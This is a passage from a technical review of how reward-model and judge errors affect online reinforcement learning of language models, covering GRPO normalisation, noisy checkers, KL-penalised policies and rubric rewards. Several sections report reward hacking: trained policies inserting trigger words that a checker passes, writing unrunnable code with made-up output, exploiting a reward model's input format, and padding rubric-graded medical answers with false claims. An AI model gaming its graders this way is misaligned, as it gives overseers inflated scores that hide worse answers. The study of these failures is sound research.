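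Group scaling would have been a harder test for that reward model, because it would almost exactly restore the gaps that the researchers had shrunk on those prompts. But they used GRPO only to repeat the comparison of four public reward models, and they appear to have kept the group size at two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the score difference, so the higher-scored answer gets +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the gap.

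The results for Pythia-1B show that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal results even then:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | True gain, RLOO | True gain, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 70.0% | 0.176 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53 | 70.0% | 0.148 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.54 | 70.5% | 0.173 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.55 | 63.9% | 0.108 | 0.080 |

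The first two reward models were equally accurate, but one produced almost twice the gain of the other with GRPO, possibly because they misordered different pairs of answers. Misordering an excellent answer and a terrible one does more harm than misordering two similar answers, though each counts as one error.

RM-Gemma-2B's own score again rose the most, by 0.477, but this doesn't show that the policy learned faster from it. With normalised advantages, a judge's own score initially rises in proportion to the spread of its scores, so the same change in the policy produces a larger rise when the judge's scores are more spread out.

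A direct test would train a policy with GRPO on an accurate, low-variance judge, use groups larger than two, and vary the scoring noise.

### How scale changes the weight of each prompt

Online RL doesn't need scores to be at comparable levels across prompts, but without group scaling it does need the gaps between scores to be comparable. Suppose answers to maths and essay prompts vary equally in quality, but a judge spreads its scores four times as widely on maths. The maths prompts will then affect the policy four times as strongly. Group scaling removes this imbalance, but it also removes justified differences in spread, so eight nearly identical answers can affect the policy as much as eight that range from excellent to dangerous.

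For pass-or-fail rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate the effect exactly. If k of G answers pass, the standard deviation of the rewards is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The update points from the failed answers towards the successful ones. Its size is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, if the rewards are divided by σ, and to σ² if they are not. In a group of eight answers, the update from one success is 66% as strong as the update from four successes with the division, and 44% as strong without it.

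This explains two complaints about GRPO that seem to contradict each other. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that GRPO suppresses groups of users whose pass rates are extreme. The division gives prompts with extreme pass rates more weight than they would have without it, but still less than prompts with a pass rate near 50%. The personalised method instead divides by a standard deviation calculated from each preference group's past rewards.

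On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that the division raises the extreme problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. Whether this helps depends on the grader. A single success on a hard problem is valuable if a reliable check confirmed it, but may be a false pass if a judge graded it.

### Groups with no spread

Normalising does not help when every answer in a group has the same score, because there are no differences to enlarge and every advantage is zero. With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate p, the probability of such a group is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where G is the group size. At a success rate of 5%, this is 66% for groups of eight and 4% for groups of 64. Bay and Yearick estimate that, on Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would give no signal.

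*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards these groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. If kept, the groups would shrink the average update and make it more sensitive to noise, and they become more common as the policy learns to answer more prompts reliably. The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 answers per prompt and tested it on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Adding this filter to their other changes raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change.

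But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is between two and three problems. The filter was also the last of several changes, and it might have helped less on its own. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that after accuracy peaked, around step 75, training improved less with the filter than without it. The filter also increased the compute needed for sampling.

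The filter makes better use of each batch but produces no signal on the discarded prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that filtering biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and instead samples more answers to the hard prompts. This works when a larger sample is likely to include a success, but it doesn't help if the judge gives good and bad answers the same score.

*DAPO* used an exact check of the final answer, and its filter works less well with a judge. A judge may give equal scores to answers of different quality, and the filter then discards a useful prompt. A noisy judge may also give different scores to equally good answers, and the filter then keeps a group that provides no useful training signal. With a judge, the filter needs a minimum spread in scores that accounts for the judge's noise.

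Landesberg's judge tied 67% of pairs, so if those pairs had been groups of two, about two-thirds of the groups would have given no signal. Larger groups are less often completely tied, but can still contain little information. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures both the share of tied pairs and the share of fully tied groups. In its example, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. GRPO gives each of the first six an advantage of +0.47, and the last two −0.28 and −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer, but not which of the six top-rated answers to prefer.

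Adding a second reward can hide the lack of signal in a judge's scores. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) combines a score for the reasoning with a check of whether the result works. If a judge scores the reasoning and gives every answer in a group the same value, only the check affects the ranking. Scores that vary only slightly have almost the same effect. If half of the answers pass a check worth one point, and judge A's scores are added and are independent of whether an answer passes, the judge contributes only 0.05% of the variance in the total. Dividing the total by its standard deviation doesn't raise that share.

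### Trivial gaps at full size

Suppose a judge scores seven answers 80 out of 100 and an eighth 81. GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 100. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, calls this an "illusory advantage" and argues that the policy then optimises for meaningless differences between nearly equal scores, which leads to reward hacking.

Pass-or-fail rewards limit the inflation, because a group of eight with both passes and failures always has a standard deviation of at least 0.33. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that fractional rewards have no such limit. Its language models learn to recommend items, and one of their rewards is the share of people who named the item. When only one recommendation in a group succeeds, it gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did.

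With this averaged reward and group scaling, training on Llama-3.2-3B became unstable. After about 850 steps, the policy's KL distance from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47. Scaling over the whole batch avoided the problem. But after the researchers added a control on length, group scaling improved the results on a two-billion-parameter Qwen model. They describe the inflation as a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

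*STAR-GRPO* (2026) tries to estimate how reliable each group's scores are, and shrinks the normalised advantages in unreliable groups. It assesses every answer in two ways and uses the agreement between the assessments as a measure of reliability. In one experiment, the policy could exploit the format in which the reward model read its answers. Shrinking the advantages stopped the runaway rise in the exploited score and improved the score under a standard format. The method would still treat scores as reliable if both assessments made the same errors.

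### Keeping or reshaping the gaps

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. In maths tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it preserved reasoning performance and made incorrect answers much shorter. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by answer length, which is the more likely reason for the shorter answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Its rewards also came from a correctness check rather than a reward model or judge.

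*AlphaBet* (2026) tests the effect of the division alone. It trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, using rewards that are highest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. Runs with and without the division were about equally accurate in picking the most likely outcome, but the division made the probabilities steadily worse, mainly because they became too extreme.

For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance, the policy's forecasts cluster around 80%, and the reward is minus the squared error. Raising the forecast slightly increases the reward at a rate of 0.4 if the event happens and reduces it at a rate of 1.6 if it doesn't. The average is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.6 = −0.2, so training lowers the forecasts towards 70%. Group scaling makes the upward and downward updates equally strong. Because the upward updates occur more often, the forecasts then move further above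 70%.

A developer can also reshape the scores before training. The transformation from Wang and colleagues in the first section, log σ(r − r_ref), shrinks the gaps among answers that are better than the reference. Group scaling doesn't undo this, because it cancels only shifts and changes of scale. For four answers scoring −3, 0, 3 and 6 relative to the reference, the normalised gap between the best two is 0.89 without the transformation and 0.04 with it. Training then concentrates on avoiding poor answers. With groups of two, the transformation doesn't change the normalised advantages, because they depend only on which answer scores higher and the transformation preserves that order.

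Razin and colleagues note that earlier work on transforming rewards didn't examine the effect on the speed of policy gradient training. Such transformations are unlikely to help judge A. A smooth function is usually close to a straight line over a range as narrow as 0.51 to 0.54, so it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

### Scoring a group together

Asking the judge to compare answers can add information that rescaling can't. *AffectOmni* (2026) shows the judge all the answers in a group at once and asks for relative scores from 1 to 10, because scores tend to cluster when answers are judged separately. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) builds rewards for long-form answers from comparisons within the group.

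*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from comparisons, tested two judges, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, and found that both were more accurate when they compared descriptions than when they scored them. Flash gave 274 descriptions a score of 0 and 731 a score of 9, so half of the pairs tied. When it ranked the same material, only 2.7% tied. Flash was 1.4 points more accurate than Flash-Lite at ranking but 1.8 points less accurate at scoring, so a developer who chose between them by their scoring accuracy would have picked the worse judge for ranking.

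When descriptions were nearly equal in quality, every format's accuracy was close to chance. A ranking still puts one description first, and group scaling gives that arbitrary choice the same weight as a real difference. Allowing the judge to declare a tie avoids this, but leaves some groups with no signal.

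## Which scoring errors harm online RL, and which do not?

In online RL, the harm from a scoring error depends less on how often it occurs than on which answers it affects. Random errors mostly slow training down, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger may ruin training. Some errors help because they keep the policy from converging on a mediocre answer.

### Random errors

Suppose a checker gives an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. As in the filtering example, let t be the share of correct answers that pass and f the share of wrong answers that pass. If nothing else about an answer affects its chance of passing, its expected score is

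f + (t − f) · c,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, use this formula to compare results on noisy checkers. Every answer receives the f, so it drops out of the advantage, and the gap between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to t − f. A checker with rates of 90% and 10% therefore keeps 80% of the signal.

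The stricter checker from the filtering example, with rates of 50% and 1%, produced cleaner training data but keeps only 49% of the signal in RL.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the effect of t − f by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs. They flipped the unit-test results at random and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

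| Correct programs that pass (t) | Wrong programs that pass (f) | t − f | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training helped when t was larger than f and destroyed the model's ability when f was larger. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. But training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught up. With a KL penalty, even unlimited training wouldn't close the gap, because in the formula for the best attainable policy, keeping 80% of the signal has the same effect as raising the penalty's coefficient β by 25%.

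In the two settings with a difference of 0.3, false passes did more harm than false rejections. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. In groups of eight, on a prompt that the policy solves 13% of the time, this division makes the average update towards correct answers about a quarter stronger with the strict checker than with the lenient one. The advantage might not last, because the same theory predicts that late in training the policy's errors disappear faster with a checker that never rejects a correct answer.

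The effect of random errors also depends on whether they apply to a whole group at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. Inverting all the test results for a group with probability 10% gave a final validation score of 0.883, against 0.884 with clean rewards. Inverting each answer's results separately at the same rate gave 0.863, though from only two runs. Even at 20%, whole-group errors lowered the score by less than one point on average, but the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points.

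Both kinds of error, inverting a whole group's scores and inverting a single answer's score, give each answer the same expected score. They affect training differently because GRPO normalizes scores within each group. If all eight answers in a group are correct, inverting every score leaves the scores equal, so there is no update. Inverting only one score gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, so training strongly discourages a correct answer.

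Tolerance for noise also varies between policies. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although t − f was still 0.4.

### Errors that the policy can learn

Real checkers' mistakes usually follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), in which a rule-based maths checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. The rule-based checker's mistakes come largely from rigid matching, which can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. A policy can learn to avoid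 that form, and it can also learn which wrong answers a checker accepts.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) planted such patterns in an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. When trained with the unmodified checker, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base both improved from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

Rejecting correct answers that shared a pattern did little lasting harm. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting symbol, the policies stopped using it and then learned normally. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a checker rejects every answer to some kind of question, the policy can't learn from those questions.

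False passes did much more harm when they followed a pattern. In one test, any answer containing the word "Certainly" passed, and in another, any answer containing "python" did. According to Gupta and Joshi, the final accuracy was 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start of otherwise sensible solutions. Progress then stopped because nearly every answer passed, so scores within a group no longer differed. With "python", the policy wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

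To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. If these answers are worse than average, rewarding them trains the policy to give worse answers, and a common trigger leads to collapse. If they are better than average, training with a common trigger usually levels off instead. A rare trigger tends to disappear if its answers are worse than average, because training on correct answers makes it rarer still. If its answers are better than average, the trigger spreads with them, and false passes become more common.

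The checker's initial error rate therefore predicts the outcome poorly. In another test, the checker accepted wrong sums if they were close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. Accepting only those on one side reduced the initial number of false passes but led to worse results, probably because it taught the policy to err in that direction.

Egashira and colleagues mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off by using the exact checker for one step in ten. They had to use it for every second step to prevent the collapse with "python". The policy usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

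These are planted errors in one arithmetic task, but similar failures occur with real judges. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge passed answers that merely began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the average reward can keep rising in such a run while correctness falls.

### Errors above and below the average

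Scores on a scale allow errors that a pass-or-fail reward can't produce, such as giving a mediocre answer the score of a terrible one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies these errors by their effect on how fast true quality rises. Its analysis starts from the push that policy gradient training gives each answer, which equals the answer's probability times its advantage.

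An error in an answer's score is usually harmless if the score is below the policy's average. Suppose the average is 0.5 and a judge swaps the scores of two poor answers, giving 0.2 to the worse one and 0 to the other. Training still makes both less likely. The average score rises during training, so an answer that starts below it stays below it. However, a wrongly low score matters if the answer is the best one available, because training then pushes the policy away from the answer it should learn.

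Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also harmless, at least for a while, because the push on an answer is proportional to its probability. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ only on sufficiently rare answers, training with either one for a fixed time gives nearly the same policy. But the answers must be much rarer when that time is longer. In units where every answer's features have length 1, each extra unit of training time lowers the permitted probability by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out a rare false pass becoming common in a long run.

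Scoring a bad answer highly is harmful because training makes that answer more common. A middling score can also do harm if the bad answer is common and the score is above average. The policy may then move towards that answer first and take a long time to move away from it, even though the best answer scores higher.

### Settling on a mediocre answer

The same thing can happen when every score is correct. In an example from Shang and colleagues, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and bad ones −1. If the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 50% of the time, and each of 49 bad answers 1% of the time, the average reward is −0.08. If a judge wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98.

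| Answer | Probability | Push with correct scores | Push if the mediocre answer scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.0108 | +0.0198 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.44 | −0.01 |
| Each bad answer | 1% | −0.0092 | −0.0002 |

With correct scores, the push on the mediocre answer is about 41 times as strong as the push on the best one. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer at first becomes less likely. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best answer's advantage is only about 0.2. Its probability is also tiny by then, so the push on it is close to zero. With the wrong score, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and its probability rises from the start.

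Low reward variance at the start can't explain the delay. The initial variance in this example is 0.81 with correct scores and only 0.04 with the error. The variance collapses later, when the policy has settled on the mediocre answer. A run can therefore stall even if the judge passes a check of initial reward variance.

The stalling theorem quantifies the effect on training time. Let π₀(y*) be the initial probability of the best answer. With correct scores, getting close to the best reward takes time at least proportional to π₀(y*)^(−14/13). If the mediocre answer gets the lowest score instead, it takes time at most proportional to π₀(y*)^(−1). The difference between the two times grows without limit as π₀(y*) approaches zero. Shang and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern, both with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from samples.

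The ratio between the theorem's bounds grows without limit as the best answer gets rarer, but it grows slowly because the two exponents are close. Making the best answer 8,192 times rarer only doubles this ratio, though the real ratio could be larger. The theorem also requires the mediocre answer to have most of the probability from the start. If its reward is 0.8, the conditions allow the bad answers at most 8% of the probability, so the mediocre answer must have more than 90%.

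The proofs cover a single prompt and exact gradients. They also assume a *linear softmax* policy, in which each answer has fixed features and training changes only their weights. The main theorem further assumes that no two answers share features, so what the policy learns about one answer does not carry over to another. When Shang and colleagues relax this assumption, the result depends on how similar the best and mediocre answers are. If their features conflict, the delay is longer, and the policy may never reach the best answer. If they are very similar, giving the mediocre answer a middling reward can help the policy reach the best one, and may be necessary.

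A developer shouldn't make a rule of lowering the scores of mediocre answers. Scoring them too low helps only if the policy already gives a better answer often enough to learn from it, and if learning the mediocre answer wouldn't lead towards the better one.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary accuracy counts every misordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware accuracy* that doesn't count a mistake if the rejected answer scores below the average for the policy's answers to that prompt. Suppose the average is 0.5, the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would push both answers down. If the rejected answer scored 0.6, both measures would count an error. Calculating the average requires sampling answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with an RL run.

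The researchers tested the measure by training four language models, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with each of 13 reward models. The language models had between one and three billion parameters. The researchers used RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, ran each pairing three times, and treated ArmoRM's score as true quality. They then compared how well different accuracy measures predicted the gain in true quality.

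Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. The pattern was similar on other prompts and with a GPT model as the final judge. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so harm-aware accuracy isn't reliable enough to be the only basis for choosing a reward model.

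Giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to produce didn't consistently help. The measures predicted the gain much better when the researchers calculated them on the RL training prompts instead of on RewardBench 2. This suggests that the choice of test prompts may matter as much as the choice of accuracy measure.

Harm-aware accuracy also gives full credit to a reward model that scores both answers in a pair low, even if the preferred answer is excellent and training should make it more common. Fixing this flaw would require knowing how good the preferred answer is compared with the policy's usual ones, and a preference label doesn't contain that information.

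### Partial credit

Developers face the stalling problem when they decide how to score a task with several requirements. If an answer meets one of two requirements, they could give it half the reward or none. With half the reward, the policy can settle on half-correct answers, although this option seems more informative than giving none.

Shang and colleagues tested both rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. They built several datasets and added a different pair of checkable instructions, such as to begin the answer with a verb, to every prompt in each one. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the policy followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

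When the policy initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

In some cases with a large initial difference, however, the policy learned both instructions quickly with partial credit and failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward. This may be because following one instruction need not interfere with following another. If the policy can learn to begin with a verb without changing the rest of its answer, an answer that follows only that instruction is a useful step towards one that follows both.

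The all-or-nothing reward also needs some complete successes, because a group with none gives no signal. Shang and colleagues cite work by Yiyou Sun and colleagues in which the policy almost never succeeded completely at first. In that work, starting with partial credit and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

### The same errors in reranking

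Underrating a mediocre answer can speed up RL by changing what the policy learns. Reranking doesn't change the policy, so the error has no such benefit there, and it can do great harm when better answers are rare. With correct scores, best-of-4 reranking of the example policy's answers gives an average quality of 0.70. If the judge scores the mediocre answer −1, the same as the bad ones, the average falls to −0.05.

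A middling score for a bad answer does no harm in reranking as long as the pool contains an answer with a higher score, but in online RL it can delay training on every prompt where the bad answer is common.

Rare answers that the judge overrates can harm reranking immediately, but they harm online RL later, as training makes them more common. Suppose a policy gives a certain bad answer once in 1,000 samples, and the judge scores it above everything else. Best-of-16 reranking returns that answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns it 63% of the time. In online RL, the answer's low probability keeps the first updates towards it small, so early training may look healthy. But each update that makes the answer more common also makes the next update towards it larger.

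## Does accuracy at the top matter for online RL too?

Accuracy at the top of the ranking matters for online RL too if training runs long enough or the KL penalty is weak. The policy then mostly gives the answers the judge scores highest, which are also the ones that reranking returns. Early in training, or with a strong penalty, wide score gaps between good and bad answers matter more.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

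For one prompt, online RL with a KL penalty maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The KL distance is zero when the policy equals the starting policy π₀, and its unit is the nat. The first section stated without proof that the best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r(y), as in the derivation of DPO, and substituting the result into the objective gives

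β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy.

Under this policy, a score gap of 0.2 between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 7.4 when β is 0.1 and by about 10¹⁷ when β is 0.005. As β shrinks, the best policy gives the top-scoring answer almost every time, however small its lead.

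The table shows the average true quality of the best policy in the four-answer example, where judge A has the correct order and judge B has the wide gaps.

| β | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Judge B is better when β is above about 0.013, and judge A is better below that. As β falls, judge B's result also peaks and then declines slightly, because the weaker penalty lets the policy concentrate on the second-best answer. These results are the end points of training, and judge A's would take much longer to reach.

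The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so using judge A with β = 0.005 has the same effect as multiplying its scores by 20 and using β = 0.1. GRPO also rescales the scores when it divides by their standard deviation. Judge A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.011, so a β of 0.1 acts at first like one of about 0.001.

Comparing the judges at the same β therefore partly compares the units of their scores. With β = 0.1, judge B's policy moves 1.02 nats from its starting point, while judge A's moves only 0.006. If a developer lowers β for judge A until its policy also moves 1.02 nats, that policy reaches a true quality of 0.97, compared with 0.82 for judge B's. In this example, the judge with the better ranking produces the policy with higher true quality whenever both policies have moved the same distance.

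But a low β also magnifies small, consistent errors. Suppose both judges score the worst answer 0.04 too high. With β = 0.005, judge A's result falls from 0.96 to 0.13, because the worst answer now has the highest score. Judge B's result stays at 0.80. If a judge ranks the top answers correctly but separates them by tiny gaps, a developer can rely on that ranking only if the judge's consistent errors are smaller than the gaps.

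### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, apply the same formula to a policy with a continuous range of answers. They assume that the true quality of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so average true quality equals the win rate against the starting policy. They also assume that the reward model's scores are spread in the same way, though perhaps in a different order. The best policy then has an average true quality of

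∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

where q(u) is the true quality of answers with score u. This has the same form as the integral for best-of-n reranking, with e^(u/β) in place of uⁿ⁻¹. When β is 0.1, 63% of the weight falls on the top tenth of scores. With a perfect reward model, the result is almost the same as for best-of-9: an average quality of 0.90 at a distance of 1.3 nats.

To see where errors do harm, take two reward models that each reverse the order of half of the answers. One reverses the better half and the other the worse half. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 75%, but the formula gives very different results:

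| β | Distance in nats | No errors | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Errors in the worse half of responses stop mattering as β falls, but errors in the better half cancel nearly all the gain. Zhang and colleagues plot similar curves and find that a reward model that ranks only the top 10% correctly approaches the best possible win rate at moderate distances.

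They conclude that reward hacking comes from failing to tell excellent answers from merely great ones. Their formula supports a slightly different conclusion, that quality can collapse only if bad answers are among those with the highest scores. If a reward model reverses the order of only the top tenth of answers, the policy's quality can never fall more than 0.1 below the ideal, because every answer in that tenth is good.

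We also can't use the theorem to tell whether accuracy at the top matters more than wide gaps, because its assumption about the spread of scores excludes judges like judge A. And it assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, so it doesn't cover a judge that overrates only the bad answers with some trigger word.

### Rubrics for telling good answers apart

A starting policy rarely produces excellent answers, so a developer has few of them for training or testing a reward model. Zhang and colleagues took such answers from stronger models. To keep the reward from depending on those models' style, they used a *rubric*, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the total weight.

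GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers then showed the model two answers and asked it to turn the differences between them into new or sharper criteria. On one medical prompt, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. In the longer version of the method, the researchers used the rubric to score a pool of answers, had GPT-4.1 compare the top two, and repeated the process.

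The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each kind of rubric. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from several strong models. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the policy. The last two columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B and from the untrained policy, with ties counted as errors.

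| Rubric refined with | General | Health | Finance | Accuracy on stronger answers | Accuracy on policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

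The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows. Refining the rubrics with a great pair instead of a good one improved accuracy on the stronger answers but not on the policy's own answers, and the policy trained with them did better in all three domains. In longer runs, policies trained with the simplest rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained with the most refined rubrics maintained their performance for much longer.

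The results fit the theory, but reward variance could also explain them. A tie counts as an error in the accuracy figures and gives GRPO nothing to learn from, so new criteria that break ties between good answers increase both accuracy and the reward variance late in training. The diverse rubrics also produced the best policies even though they were slightly less accurate on the stronger answers than the rubrics in the row above.

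GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, which could favour the method. But scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, from 0.300 with the first rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones.

### High rubric scores and worse answers

A rubric can also fail at the top because it leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from mistakes in applying the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and had a panel of three frontier models check the results. In each domain, one training run used GPT-4o-mini to apply the rubrics and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers from the starting policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

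The researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader marked as newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the share of these judgments that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

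However, the stronger grader didn't make the rubric a good measure of quality. The panel preferred the trained policy to the starting one on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

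Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more false claims.

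This evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran each setting only once, but it fits the weighting in the formula for π\*. Among ordinary answers, those that cover more relevant points may well be better. Strong optimization selects the answers that cover the most points, and among those, the ones that cover more may no longer be better.

The imaging criterion from *Chasing the Tail* also rewards an answer for including something. More criteria like it would separate good answers more finely, but they would not penalise padding or mistakes.

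### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge might avoid these problems by reasoning about each answer before scoring it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b's scores as the measure of true quality. They trained Qwen3 judges on those scores, some with reasoning and some without, then used each judge's scores as the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

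Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before RL did not predict the outcome. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement. The last column describes the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the trained policies late in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Late scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 86.0 | Fall |
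| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rise |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rise |

Larger judges that didn't reason only delayed the decline. The 4B judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning did much better, though it agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14B judge did.

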